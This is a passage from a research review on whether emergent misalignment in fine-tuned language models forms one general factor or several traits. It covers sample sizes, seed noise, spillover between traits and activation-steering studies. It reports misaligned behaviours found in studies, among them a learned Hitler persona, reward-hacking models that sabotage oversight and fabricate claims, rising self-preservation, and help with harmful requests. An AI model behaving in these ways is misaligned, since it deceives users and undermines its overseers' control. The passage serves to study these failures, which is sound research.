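Invariance can fail even among copies that differ only in their random seed. In another of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, copies of GPT-4.1 learned a Hitler persona from data that included the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When later prompted with "When roleplaying, be funny!", some copies never identified themselves as Hitler, while others did so in 90% of answers.

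Because of EMERGE's subject filter, copies trained on different datasets answer different prompts. Only 16 of the 400 sycophancy prompts, 23 of the hallucination prompts and one CBRN prompt remain for every dataset on which EMERGE scores the trait. A copy trained on misaligned political opinions presumably gets few or none of the political sycophancy prompts, so its sycophancy score depends on the two subsets that changed least. Centring by dataset reduces the problem, since all eight starting models answer the same prompts for a given dataset. But comparisons between copies of one starting model across datasets should use only the prompts those copies share. This is practical for deception, toxicity and anti-human sentiment but not for sycophancy.

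### Checks on the prompts

The easiest check is to split each trait's prompts in half and score each half separately. If deception is a distinct trait, scores on the two halves of the deception prompts should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on either half of the toxicity prompts. Splitting also gives deception more than one score, which is necessary to identify a separate deception factor. Splitting by template or source benchmark is a stricter test than splitting at random, because a random split puts the same templates in both halves and their agreement may come from shared wording.

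A stronger design tests every trait in every format: open questions, statements to agree or disagree with, and requests in a code template. The analyst then compares correlations within and across formats, as in Campbell and Fiske's design for judges. If deception and toxicity correlate at 0.6 within a format but at 0.2 across formats, most of their apparent relation comes from the shared format. The analyst can also run every prompt with and without a likely cue, provided they factor-analyse the two conditions separately before combining them.

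Finally, researchers can treat prompts as a random sample. They would define the pool of situations a trait is supposed to cover, draw from it without looking at which prompts separate the models best, and write several paraphrases of each. When calculating uncertainty, they would resample whole templates or sources as well as individual prompts. EMERGE's data format has a field for paraphrases, but Domingues and colleagues did not use it.

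## Too few models, and models that are not independent

Researchers can write more prompts when a trait score is unreliable, but they can't easily find more models. Petrova and Burden compared 24 released models, and Domingues and colleagues made all 104 of their fine-tuned copies from eight starting models. Having few models makes every correlation uncertain, and relatedness among the models adds to that uncertainty.

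### How far off a correlation can be

The mean correlation between behaviours in Petrova and Burden's data was 0.54. If one pair of behaviours has that correlation across 24 independent models, its 95% interval runs from 0.17 to 0.77. The interval comes from Fisher's transformation,

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n models.

Choosing between one factor and two correlated factors can require distinguishing a correlation of 0.8 from one of 0.6, as in the invented set with separate hostility and unreliability factors. A study that estimates the two correlations from separate samples needs about 100 models in each sample to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power).

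A factor analysis can work with fewer models because it pools many correlations. The eight traits in the invented set have 12 correlations within groups and 16 between them. With 24 independent models, the standard chi-square test of fit would reject the one-factor model about 98% of the time. In the noisier version of the set, where loadings drop from 0.89 to 0.55, the test would reject it only 8% of the time, barely more than the 5% expected if there were one factor. Raising that to 80% would take about 355 models. These are large-sample approximations, and the test rejects too readily in small samples, so the 98% overstates how well it would work with 24 models. Still, the quality of the trait scores matters as much as the number of models.

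*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared models' descriptions of themselves with human and language-model ratings of their responses. For one quality, responsiveness to the user's situation, 25 models were too few to settle whether a single factor drives all three measures. If one does, the correlation between self-description and human ratings must be at least the product of the other two correlations. The observed correlation was 0.18 and the product was 0.32, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.36 to 0.07, so a single factor remained possible.

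### More traits than models

Petrova and Burden measured 37 behaviours in only 24 models. Subtracting each behaviour's average removes one dimension, so the correlation matrix has a rank of at most 23, and at least 14 of its 37 eigenvalues are zero whatever the true structure. The matrix therefore has no inverse, which rules out maximum-likelihood factor analysis, the fit indices based on it, and the usual checks of sampling adequacy.

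Parallel analysis still works with few models, but its thresholds become very high. In random data with 37 traits, the second eigenvalue averages about 3.9 with 24 models, 2.2 with 100 and 1.35 with 1,000. Petrova and Burden's first component left 14.7 of the 37 units of variance unexplained, so a second component would have needed to explain more than a quarter of the remainder to pass. A factor specific to robustness or corrigibility could be real and important and still fall far below that threshold.

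The second component in their data had an eigenvalue of about 2.9. If the 14.7 units of variance left after the first component were noise spread evenly over the behaviours, the largest noise eigenvalue would seldom exceed 2.1, which suggests a second factor. But behaviours with low loadings keep far more of their variance, and this unevenness raises that 2.1 threshold, possibly to near 2.9. This rough check therefore doesn't settle whether there is a second factor, though the published parallel analysis seems to.

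If a method is likely to give the same result under either hypothesis, that result is weak evidence for either one. Suppose parallel analysis keeps one factor in 99% of samples when there is one factor, and in 95% when there are two strongly correlated factors. Finding one factor then raises the odds that there is only one by about 4%.

### When high loadings excuse a small sample

Contreras cites a rule of thumb from human psychology that a factor analysis needs at least 100 people, or five for every questionnaire item. In *Sample Size in Factor Analysis* (1999), MacCallum, Widaman and colleagues argued against fixed rules like this and showed that the sample needed depends on how much variance the measures share (their communalities) and how many measures each factor has. When communalities are high and every factor has several measures, fewer than 100 people can be enough. When communalities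 are low, several hundred may be needed. In *Exploratory Factor Analysis with Small Sample Sizes* (2009), De Winter, Dodou and Wieringa found in simulations that samples well below 50 can give reliable results if loadings are high, factors are few and measures are many.

Petrova and Burden's general factor meets these conditions fairly well, since many behaviours load above 0.9 on it. A new set of 24 similar models would probably produce much the same factor.

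A small sample is harder to excuse for behaviours with low loadings, which are the ones that might be separate traits. Accepting valid corrections has a loading of 0.47. If that is treated as a correlation across 24 independent models, its 95% interval is 0.08 to 0.73, so the general factor could explain anywhere from 1% to 53% of the behaviour's variance. Guidance on recovering loadings is also little help in deciding whether one factor is really two that correlate at 0.8 or 0.9. High loadings that replicate well could also come from halo effects or incoherence.

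### Relatives count for less

Copies of one starting model resemble one another, so an extra copy adds less information than a new model would. Survey statisticians describe this with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of a score's variance that lies between groups. For n copies in equal groups of m, the effective sample size is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

EMERGE's 104 copies form eight groups of 13. They count as 104 independent copies if ρ is 0, about 15 (104/7) if ρ is 0.5, and eight if ρ is 1.

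The formula applies to the precision of an average. For the correlation between two traits, the product of their ρ values roughly replaces ρ, so two traits that each have a ρ of 0.5 give an effective sample size of 26.

EMERGE's true effective dimensionality is probably lower. After centring by dataset, the starting models' rankings have an average correlation of 0.80 across datasets. If we take 0.80 as a rough ρ for every trait, the effective sample size is about 12. A correlation of 0.75, typical of EMERGE's traits, would then have a 95% interval of 0.31 to 0.93. Even 12 may be too high, because three of the eight starting models are Gemmas and three are Qwens. Domingues and colleagues accept that their published intervals, which come from resampling prompts, understate the total uncertainty.

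Released models from the same developer are not independent either. Developers account for about 85% of the variance in Petrova and Burden's overall scores, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.79 after correcting for chance. If single behaviours cluster as strongly, the 24 models provide about as much information as 10 independent ones, and the interval around a correlation of 0.54 widens to between −0.14 and 0.87. The evidence for a general factor holds after this correction, because the largest eigenvalue of random data from ten models would rarely exceed 10, and theirs was 22.3. But there is almost no chance of finding a modest second factor with ten models.

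### Repeated runs do not add models

Researchers sometimes make a small sample look large by counting repeated answers as separate observations. Contreras's study addresses this problem openly. Contreras gave 25 models from 17 developers a questionnaire about their own behaviour, 30 times each. The factor analysis used 240 items and the first 15 runs, which made a table of 375 rows. Contreras weighted each row by 1/15 so that the effective sample size was 25. That is the right sample size to report, but weighting every row equally does not change the correlations.

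Contreras then averaged each model's runs and repeated the analysis on the resulting 25 rows. The same five factors appeared. Their Tucker congruence with the original factors (the cosine similarity between two sets of loadings) was at least 0.990, and factors are conventionally considered equivalent at 0.95. The second 15 runs also reproduced the factors, with a congruence of at least 0.957.

These checks show that the factors do not come from run-to-run noise. Contreras also presents them as evidence that the factors would generalise to new models, but they can't show that, because every version of the analysis uses the same 25 models. If a quirk of this set created a factor, averaging the runs would not remove that factor.

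Repeated runs may also have distorted the count of factors. Parallel analysis suggested 19, but Contreras dismissed most of them as minor method factors and settled on five for their replicability and interpretability. A simpler explanation for the high count may be that the random tables had 375 rows, one per run, instead of 25, one per model. The largest eigenvalue from random data would be about 3 with 375 rows and about 16 with 25, so under a threshold meant for 375 independent respondents, many chance differences among 25 models would count as factors. A small sample can therefore produce too many factors as well as too few, depending on whether the analyst counts runs or models as rows.

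### Training luck

A random seed fixes the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples. EMERGE has only one seed per combination of starting model and dataset, so if Llama became more deceptive after training on bad medical advice than on bad legal advice, we can't tell from the scores whether the dataset or chance caused the difference. This matters most for the order-reversal test among copies of one starting model, because chance variation in a single run could produce a reversal by itself.

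Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, give some idea of how much results can depend on the random seed. They trained one version of each of 12 open-weight models on insecure code and another on secure code, then repeated the training with a second seed. They scored each version's completions of 240 neutral sentence openings for alignment, from 0 to 10. Only two models showed a statistically significant difference between the insecure and secure versions with both seeds, and three more showed one with a single seed.

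| Model | Effect, first seed | Effect, second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

The effect for Llama-3.1-70B doubled with a change of seed. Yet the effects under the two seeds correlate at 0.97, or 0.79 without DeepSeek-V3.1, because the second seed gave the larger effect for all five models. A shift that all models share doesn't change the correlations between traits. If a seed puts the training examples in the same order for every model, some of the variation due to the seed may be shared. But five models are a small sample, and a selective one, because each had an effect with at least one seed.

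On these figures, seed noise and measurement noise together would account for 3% to 21% of the differences among models. The upper end is close to the level of about a fifth at which deception could still be a facet of EMERGE's general factor. Schreiber and Goldstein used a different measure, so this doesn't overturn the tentative case for deception as a separate trait, but it does show that one seed is too few to be sure.

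Differences between random seeds can also create a general factor. In the same study, Qwen3-235B stayed aligned until step 24 of 40 with one seed but only until step 12 with the other. A researcher who stops every run at the same step will catch some copies early in the change and others late. If all traits worsen once misalignment begins, the copies that are further along will score higher on every trait. The correlation would reflect a real process within training, but differences in timing would inflate it.

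Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts, shows similar variation. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) taught copies of Llama-3.3-70B to exploit faulty coding tests. Five runs of one recipe ended with misalignment scores from 0.25 to 0.36. Four runs that began with training on documents favourable to reward hacking ended between 0.37 and 0.55. The spread in the first group implies that two runs of the same recipe would differ by more than 0.13 about one time in 20, so comparing single runs could easily mislead.

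With several runs, Jose and Stastny could test the difference between the recipes properly. There are 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of five and four, and no division separates the scores more cleanly than the real one, which gives a p-value of 1/126, or 0.008. The second recipe also scored higher on average on all ten components of the overall measure, but this does not show that the components rise and fall together from run to run. Five runs are far too few to test that, because even a correlation of 0.8 across five runs has a 95% interval of −0.28 to 0.99.

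Other changes to training may matter less. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) tried different learning schedules for one narrow fine-tune and found no strong runs with better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss. This suggests that broad misalignment is a fairly stable result of that training, but the paper varied schedules rather than seeds.

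Using three seeds is becoming common. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), for example, reports the mean of three runs. Averaging three runs cuts the variance due to random seeds to a third. But the mean doesn't show whether a seed that raises deception also raises toxicity, which is what a factor analyst would most like to know.

Fine-tuning on harmless data is another way to estimate the noise. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) counts a rise in misalignment as real only if it exceeds what harmless data produces in the same model, with the cut-off set so that at most 5% of held-out harmless runs exceed it. The same idea would work for correlations. If deception and toxicity rise together across EMERGE's control copies, trained on good answers, some of their correlation among the misaligned copies comes from fine-tuning in general.

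### Remedies and their limits

Regularisation stabilises estimates by pulling extreme values towards more typical ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed it because they had thousands of benchmark items but fewer than 200 models. When an item happens to divide a small set of models perfectly, its discrimination has no finite best estimate, because a steeper curve always fits better. They therefore added priors that make extreme values unlikely.

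To test the effect, they split the models into random halves, fitted each half separately and took the 25 items that discriminated best in the first half. Without regularisation, these items kept 28% of their discrimination in the second half on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. With regularisation, they kept 68% and 76%. Items that look best in a small sample without regularisation therefore mostly do so by chance.

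Those percentages are probably somewhat optimistic for new kinds of model, because a random split puts models from the same family in both halves. The priors also stabilise the item estimates within each benchmark, but they add no new models to the correlations between benchmarks, so they can't show whether there are two factors or three.

Resampling whole families deals with dependence more directly. The analyst draws starting models or developers at random with replacement, keeps all the copies that belong to each one drawn, and repeats the factor analysis many times. Resampling this way can change a result. In Contreras's data, which included 906 human ratings, self-described verbosity predicted rated verbosity with a p-value of 0.011 under one correction for clustering, but the interval for the effect included zero when Contreras resampled whole models instead.

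Contreras also dropped each developer's models in turn. In 13 of the 17 cases, every factor kept a congruence of at least 0.90, but without OpenAI's four models the verbosity factor's congruence fell to 0.611. One of those four, GPT-5.4 Nano, has a self-description that scored 3.72 standard deviations below average on verbosity. That model accounts for 58% of the variance in self-described verbosity, so the factor may exist mostly because of it. Dropping Kimi K2.5, one model from another developer, lowered the boldness factor's congruence to 0.867.

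Resampling families can show that a result is fragile, but it can't measure how fragile the result is very well when there are few families. EMERGE's starting models belong to four families, which allow only 35 different resamples. Intervals from so few groups tend to be too narrow, and resampling can't represent a family that the study left out.

A simulation before the study can show whether the planned sample is large enough. The researcher generates artificial scores from each rival structure, using the planned numbers of starting models, datasets and seeds and plausible amounts of clustering and noise, then runs the intended analysis on each artificial data set. If the analysis yields one factor about equally often whichever structure generated the scores, the design needs to change before training begins. The result depends on the assumed noise and clustering, so the researcher should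 try a range of values for both.

Choosing a few traits in advance can make the scores more reliable, because each trait can have more prompts. With eight traits instead of 37, 24 models are also enough to make the correlation matrix invertible. The researcher can also name the expected groups of traits beforehand and compare the one-factor model with those groups only, instead of with every possible alternative. In the noisy version of the invented set, this reduces the number of independent models needed for 80% power from about 355 to about 135.

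The saving disappears if the researcher chooses the groups after seeing the correlations. There are 35 ways to split eight traits into two groups of four, and the best-fitting split will often appear to fit better than a single factor by chance. Even a short list of traits needs several from each expected group.

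## Changing one trait and measuring the others

Correlations show which traits occur together in the models a researcher happens to have, but not how making a model more deceptive would affect its toxicity. To find out, a researcher can train copies of a model to deceive and then measure how every other trait changes. Because the copies come from one model, differences between developers can't explain the result, as they can when traits rise together among released models.

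Intervening on a trait does not rule out every alternative explanation, because training data rarely demonstrates only one trait. For example, if a model is trained on deceptive answers that are also rude, the rudeness can raise its toxicity directly, even if deception and toxicity are separate factors.

### The rank-one test

If one factor lies behind all the traits, and every score rises in a straight line with it, each change is the product of two numbers:

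change in trait b after intervention d = strength(d) × loading(b)

If a single factor drives all the traits, a stronger intervention, meaning one that moves the factor further, produces larger changes but keeps the ratios between the traits' changes the same. In a table of these changes with interventions as rows and traits as columns, every row is then a multiple of every other row, so the table has rank one.

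Suppose that training on one dataset raises deception by 0.40 and toxicity by 0.20, and training on another raises them by 0.10 and 0.30. The increase in deception is twice the increase in toxicity for the first dataset but a third of it for the second, so the table of increases does not have rank one. The same check can be done with a difference of products, much like the tetrad difference. It would be zero with one factor, but here it is 0.40 × 0.30 − 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.10.

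Whether 0.10 is far enough from zero to count against one factor depends on the noise. If each of the four changes has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the difference of products has a standard error of about 0.03, and one factor is very unlikely. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.10, the standard error is 0.055, and one factor remains possible. For larger tables, the analyst calculates singular values, which are similar to eigenvalues but exist for a table of any shape, and counts how many are larger than chance variation between repeated training runs would produce.

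The share of variation that one dimension explains is a poor substitute for this test. In the example, the closest rank-one table accounts for 87% of the sum of squared changes, even though the trait that rises more differs between the two datasets. That table predicts changes of 0.33 and 0.28 for the first dataset and 0.21 and 0.17 for the second, with errors of up to 0.13.

A curved scale can also change the ratios when only one factor is at work. If doubling the factor doubles deception but quadruples toxicity, a weak dataset might change deception by 0.20 and toxicity by 0.05, while a strong one changes them by 0.40 and 0.20. This objection doesn't apply to the first example, which also fails the order-reversal test because the dataset with the larger effect on one trait has the smaller effect on the other.

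As with the order-reversal test, a table can pass the rank-one test because the interventions are too similar. Passing is informative only if the researcher chose datasets that should produce different profiles if the traits are separate.

### Leaving out the trained trait

When a dataset trains one of the measured traits directly, the analyst should leave that trait out of the dataset's row. For example, training on examples of lying teaches a model to lie whether or not it also makes the model worse in general. The change in deception is then strength × loading plus a direct effect, and including it would make the ratios vary even if there were only one factor.

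Excluding each trained trait's own change leaves less data for testing the one-factor model. If a study has two traits and trains each in turn, only two changes remain, and the model can fit any two values. If it trains deception, toxicity and sycophancy in turn, six changes remain, and the model makes one prediction about them. The product of three changes (toxicity after training deception, sycophancy after training toxicity, and deception after training sycophancy) must equal the product of the other three, because both products contain all three strengths and all three loadings.

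Spillover can be asymmetric even if there is only one factor. Suppose deception and toxicity both have a loading of 0.5, but training on lies raises the factor by 0.6 and training on insults raises it by only 0.2. Training on lies then raises toxicity by 0.30, while training on insults raises deception by 0.10. The difference in how much each kind of training raises the factor is enough to explain this asymmetry, even if deception does not cause toxicity.

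### Spillover among 24 traits

In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) measured spillover among 24 traits. Some are undesirable, such as spitefulness, power-seeking and sycophancy. Others are benign, such as cooperation and caring about animals, and a few concern styles of reasoning. The researchers used three models: Qwen3.5-9B, its base version (before the training that turned it into an assistant), and Nemotron-3-Super-120B.

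They induced each trait in up to four ways, and a language-model judge scored the result on all 24 traits. The table shows how closely each method's spillover onto the other traits matched across models, and how closely it matched the spillover from supervised fine-tuning on the same model. The figures are rank correlations over all pairs of an induced trait and a different measured trait.

| Method | How it induces the trait | Match across models | Match with supervised fine-tuning |
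|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | An instruction to show the trait | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Examples in the prompt | Eight answers that show the trait | 0.54 | 0.67 for the base model, 0.16 for Qwen3.5-9B |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Training on 50 answers that show the trait | 0.71 | – |
| Reinforcement learning | Training with the judge's score for the trait as the reward | 0.63 | 0.42 |

To reduce overlap between the measures, the researchers scored every reference answer on every trait and replaced questions whose answers also differed on other traits. A second judge rescored 1,200 responses, and its scores correlated with the first judge's at 0.92. The researchers also dropped 24 of the 240 attempts because they had barely changed the intended trait. In the remaining attempts, the other traits changed on average about a quarter as much as the intended one.

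The match of 0.71 for supervised fine-tuning suggests that spillover is partly predictable, but all three models learned from the same 50 answers per trait. If the answers meant to show narcissism were also reckless, every model would have become more reckless. Hunter and colleagues accept that they can't cleanly separate the effect of the data from properties of the models. The 0.63 for reinforcement learning is better evidence that the models share something, because each model generated its own answers. However, the same judge gave both the rewards and the final scores, so a halo effect in that judge could have raised this figure.

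Each combination of trait, method and model had only one run, so the study can't measure noise directly. Noise alone probably doesn't explain why the results from supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning correlate at only 0.42. If errors are independent between models, the agreement across models gives a lower bound on each method's reliability, and two methods with the same underlying spillover should have correlated at roughly 0.6 or more.

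A low correlation between methods does not rule out one factor. Under one factor, each result is the strength of the induced change multiplied by the measured trait's loading, and the strengths can differ between methods. Reinforcement learning might be very effective at inducing narcissism and weak at inducing spitefulness, while supervised fine-tuning does the opposite. The correlation over all pairs of induced and measured traits would then fall, even though the ratios between measured traits stayed the same. Hunter and colleagues did not compare those ratios or report the rank of their tables.

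To test symmetry, they used the effect of trait B on trait A to forecast the effect of A on B. The forecasts correlated with the measured effects at 0.18 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.56 for reinforcement learning. If strengths and loadings are unrelated, a one-factor model predicts a correlation near zero, so 0.18 is not evidence against a single factor.

The higher figure for reinforcement learning may come from the method itself. In an idealised version, each small step of training follows the gradient of trait A's score, the direction in which that score rises fastest. Trait B's score then changes in proportion to the dot product of the two traits' gradients, which is the same whichever trait the researcher trains. Supervised fine-tuning makes particular answers more probable instead of maximising a score, so it lacks this symmetry. Real reinforcement learning only approximates the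 idealised version, but it should produce symmetric spillover whether the traits share one factor or several.

Some individual results do count against a single factor. Averaged over the three models, fine-tuning for narcissism, resource acquisition and power-seeking changed spitefulness by −0.05, −0.17 and 0.12 in standardised units. Fine-tuning for virtue ethics raised spitefulness by 0.56, so training can change it. A single factor could explain the small changes only if the first three kinds of training hardly moved that factor, but then they should have left all the other traits nearly unchanged too. The traits they target mostly rise and fall together in the study's factor analysis, which suggests that inducing one of them does affect the others.

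Hunter and colleagues contrast this with the Dark Factor in human personality, which implies that narcissism and spitefulness should rise together. Forecasts based on human trait correlations matched the supervised fine-tuning results at only 0.32. Claude Opus 5.5 did about equally well at best when it forecast from other theories or from no theory.

### Three factors and five missing traits

Hunter and colleagues ran the factor analysis on 19 of the traits, treating the altered versions of each model as a separate population of 73 to 89 rows. Three factors accounted for about half of the variance. The first combines narcissism, claims of superintelligence, risk-taking, power-seeking and sycophancy. The second sets agreeableness and caring about the user against punitiveness and spitefulness. The third combines honesty and humility, cooperation and rule-based ethics. All three recurred in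 every model, with a congruence of at least 0.92.

This is good evidence of repeatable groups of traits, but it can't show whether the groups share a general factor. The researchers used varimax rotation, which spreads any general factor across the three factors. An oblique rotation would show how strongly the three correlate.

The estimate of three factors is also uncertain. Parallel analysis supported three factors in two of the models and four in the third. But it assumes independent rows, and many of these rows repeat the same target trait with a different method, which could make the count too high. With supervised fine-tuning alone, parallel analysis supported only one or two factors, but those analyses had just 14 to 18 rows for 19 traits and would probably have missed a modest second or third factor.

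Hunter and colleagues do not report excluding the trained trait's own score from this analysis. A trait changes about four times as much when it is the target, so the few rows where it is the target could account for a quarter to a third of its variance. This direct effect would lower the trait's correlations with the others and make it look more separate than it is.

The factor analysis omitted five traits because they weren't regarded as personality constructs: appreciation of aesthetics, certainty, reasoning by expected value, strict adherence to procedure, and harm refusal. Harm refusal is the most serious omission for the study of misalignment because it measures whether a model helps a user to harm or sabotage a particular person or group, which is closer than narcissism to what safety benchmarks test. Without it, the analysis can't show whether helping with harm belongs to the same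 factor as spitefulness or to a separate one.

The analysis included self-preservation, but it belonged to none of the three factors, and its average loading on each was no more than 0.07. Petrova and Burden also found it nearly unrelated to their general factor. Yet benign training raised self-preservation more often than any other concerning trait, and training a model to claim sentience raised it by 1.10. Scores on the three factors would reveal little of that change.

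### Drift

Some of the spillover did not depend on which trait the researchers were inducing. Hunter and colleagues call this drift, a characteristic change that a model shows across many kinds of training. They estimated drift for each trait by averaging how much that trait changed when they trained the model on each of the others. This average alone predicted the results of supervised fine-tuning with a correlation of 0.58.

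That forecast is the simplest rank-one model, in which every intervention has the same strength. Drift can therefore be mistaken for a general factor. In an invented example, all fine-tuning raises both deception and toxicity by 0.30. One dataset raises deception by a further 0.10, and another raises toxicity by a further 0.10.

| Dataset | Change in deception | Change in toxicity | Deception without drift | Toxicity without drift |
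|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.10 |

One dimension accounts for 98% of the squared changes before the analyst subtracts drift and only 50% afterwards. The specific effects of the two datasets are entirely separate, but drift nearly hides them.

Drift affects a factor analysis of correlations only when some copies drift further than others, for instance because they trained for longer. Hunter and colleagues subtracted each method's average before their factor analysis, which removes the drift common to a method but not the differences in how far each run drifted.

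To separate drift from the effects of targeted training, they also trained three copies of each model on datasets that weren't designed to change any specific trait. On the three traits that stood out most in Qwen3.5-9B, these copies changed in the same direction as the drift estimates, but by less.

| Trait | Drift | Change after training on nothing in particular |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be sentient | 0.72 | 0.15 |
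| Helping with harmful requests | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| Caring about the user | −0.99 | −0.34 |

The right correction probably lies between the two columns. Neutral data may change a model less than data with a clear target does, so it may underestimate drift. The average over targeted runs may overestimate drift, because some targets, such as spitefulness and narcissism, could share real effects. If every dataset in a study contains bad advice, subtracting the average of all the runs would remove any real general factor along with the drift.

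Drift could also explain some surprising results. Fine-tuning for cooperation raised help with harmful requests by 0.84 and lowered caring about the user by 0.52, averaged over the three models. Qwen3.5-9B's drift was in the same direction on both traits. Fine-tuning for spitefulness also raised help with harmful requests, by 1.2. Since training on cooperation and training on spite had similar effects, the cause may be fine-tuning itself rather than the trait being trained.

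Qwen3.5-9B drifted towards its base version. Across the 24 traits, the drift correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the two versions, or 0.72 after adjusting for starting levels. Fine-tuning may therefore undo part of the training that made the model a considerate assistant. That would be a real common cause of several bad traits, but a harmless dataset could trigger it.

The model that writes the training answers also matters. In an earlier experiment, Hunter and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on answers from three other models, without asking those models to show any particular trait. Llama's traits moved towards those of the model that wrote the answers. The correlation was 0.90 for Qwen3-8B and 0.71 for GPT-4.1-mini, but only 0.38 for Nemotron, which could easily be chance. If one model writes all the datasets in a study, their effects may look alike partly for this reason.

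How much drift contributes to emergent misalignment depends on the measure. EMERGE's control copies hardly changed on average, so drift explains little of the average misalignment there. Nadaf's log-probability measure is far more sensitive to drift. On that measure, the first training step on harmless chat pushed a Qwen model towards misaligned answers slightly more than the first step on insecure code did.

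### Steering internal features

A researcher can also change a model's activations directly, without any training data, which avoids the problem of training answers that demonstrate several traits at once. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), the full paper behind OpenAI's account of the misaligned persona, did this with GPT-4o. It used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features, each with its own direction and only a few active at once.

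Researchers took the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity rose most after training on bad data. They steered the original model with each one by adding its direction to the activations, then kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest was a "toxic persona", and several others involved sarcasm or satire. The toxic persona was more active in every misaligned model they examined than in any aligned one, as we would expect of a common cause.

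Wang and colleagues then measured several kinds of misbehaviour instead of one overall score. Steering with the toxic persona produced more recommendations of illegal acts but no more factual errors. Steering with a sarcasm feature produced factual errors. The kinds of misbehaviour also varied with the training data. Models trained on insecure code were less misaligned in every category but more likely to mention a desire for control, while models trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice. Subtly wrong advice led to fewer illegal recommendations than obviously wrong advice.

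No dataset's profile matched that of any single feature. This would be puzzling if each dataset switched on one feature, but a dataset can change many at once:

change in trait b = (activity of feature 1 × its effect on b) + (activity of feature 2 × its effect on b) + …

A table built this way can have a rank as high as the number of features. The rank is one if only one feature matters, if all the features have proportional effects, or if every dataset activates the features in the same proportions. The last condition did not hold, because obviously wrong advice mainly activated features for sarcasm, while subtly wrong advice activated one for understatement.

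These results favour several causes over one, although the comparison is rough. Wang and colleagues increased each feature's strength as far as they could while keeping incoherence at or below 10%, so the features did not necessarily produce equal amounts of misalignment. A single factor could still explain the results if factual errors appear only at high levels of it, because a feature that raised it less could increase illegal recommendations without increasing factual errors. Part of the comparison between datasets also used only one seed per dataset. Finally, the autoencoder may divide one disposition among several features. The sarcasm features point in similar but not identical directions, which is consistent with such a split.

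GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding tests (reward hacking) scored 0% on the main misalignment questions, but it more often sabotaged oversight, invented facts about events after its training data ended, and claimed to have answers that required tools it didn't have. Steering the original model with the toxic persona increased the first two behaviours but not the false claims about tools. Steering with a separate feature, which is active when one character lies to another, increased all three. This kind of deception can evidently increase without the persona that dominates emergent misalignment, which fits the signs in EMERGE that deception is partly separate.

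Wang and colleagues also retrained a misaligned model on good data. The overall rate of misbehaviour fell to about zero within 35 steps. Every kind of misbehaviour they measured declined, but some had not fully returned to their original levels after 180 steps. A shared factor could explain the general decline, but the misbehaviour that remained would have to come from something specific to those behaviours or from differences in how quickly each score responds.

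### Directions shared between fine-tuned copies

In *Convergent linear representations of emergent misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues examined whether different fine-tuned copies of a model become misaligned through the same internal direction. As Wang and colleagues describe the study, the team found a direction by subtracting a model's average activations on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones. Adding this direction to an aligned model made it misaligned, and removing it from many different misaligned models made them more aligned. The team also found directions for specific kinds of misalignment, so the results resemble a bifactor model, with a general cause and narrower ones.

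Nadaf found similar agreement among three copies of a Qwen model trained on medical, financial and sports advice. After he removed the effects common to fine-tuning in general, the changes in their activations had a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for randomly generated adapters. Nadaf also removed the persona directions he had found in the original model. Doing this throughout fine-tuning cut the misalignment rate from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%.

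Removing the same directions from a finished copy cut misalignment by only 36%. Either the copy had learned other ways to produce misaligned answers, or removal is a weaker intervention after training. Removing the directions during training prevented misalignment completely, but the copy also failed to learn the bad advice it was being trained on. Nadaf accepts that he may have removed the model's ability to portray a bad character at all.

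A follow-up from October, *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026), looked for shared parts of the network as well as shared directions. It studied attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in a text. Haseeb and Tahir trained three copies of a small Qwen model on the same three subjects and ranked 368 heads in each copy by how far each head moved the original model towards misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies, an overlap that random rankings would almost never produce.

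Replacing each copy's top five heads with the original model's reduced misalignment, usually by far more than replacing random heads from the same layers.

| Training data | Before | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable. Replacing one copy's activity in these heads with another copy's recovered 59% to 119% of the heads' original effect on the preference for misaligned answers. Haseeb and Tahir used only nine prompts for these tests and one seed per dataset. They report no ranking of heads for their harmless control copy, so some of the overlap could reflect heads that matter in any fine-tuning.

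This work shows that several datasets can act through much the same mechanism, but it doesn't test whether several traits do, because Nadaf and Haseeb and Tahir both used overall measures of misalignment. If medical, financial and sports advice all push a model in the same direction, the three rows of a spillover table will be nearly proportional, but another dataset might still raise deception without raising toxicity. The three subjects are also a narrow sample, since they are the same ones that produced a "coherent" misaligned persona in Weckauff and colleagues' study.

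### Why angles between directions do not settle the count

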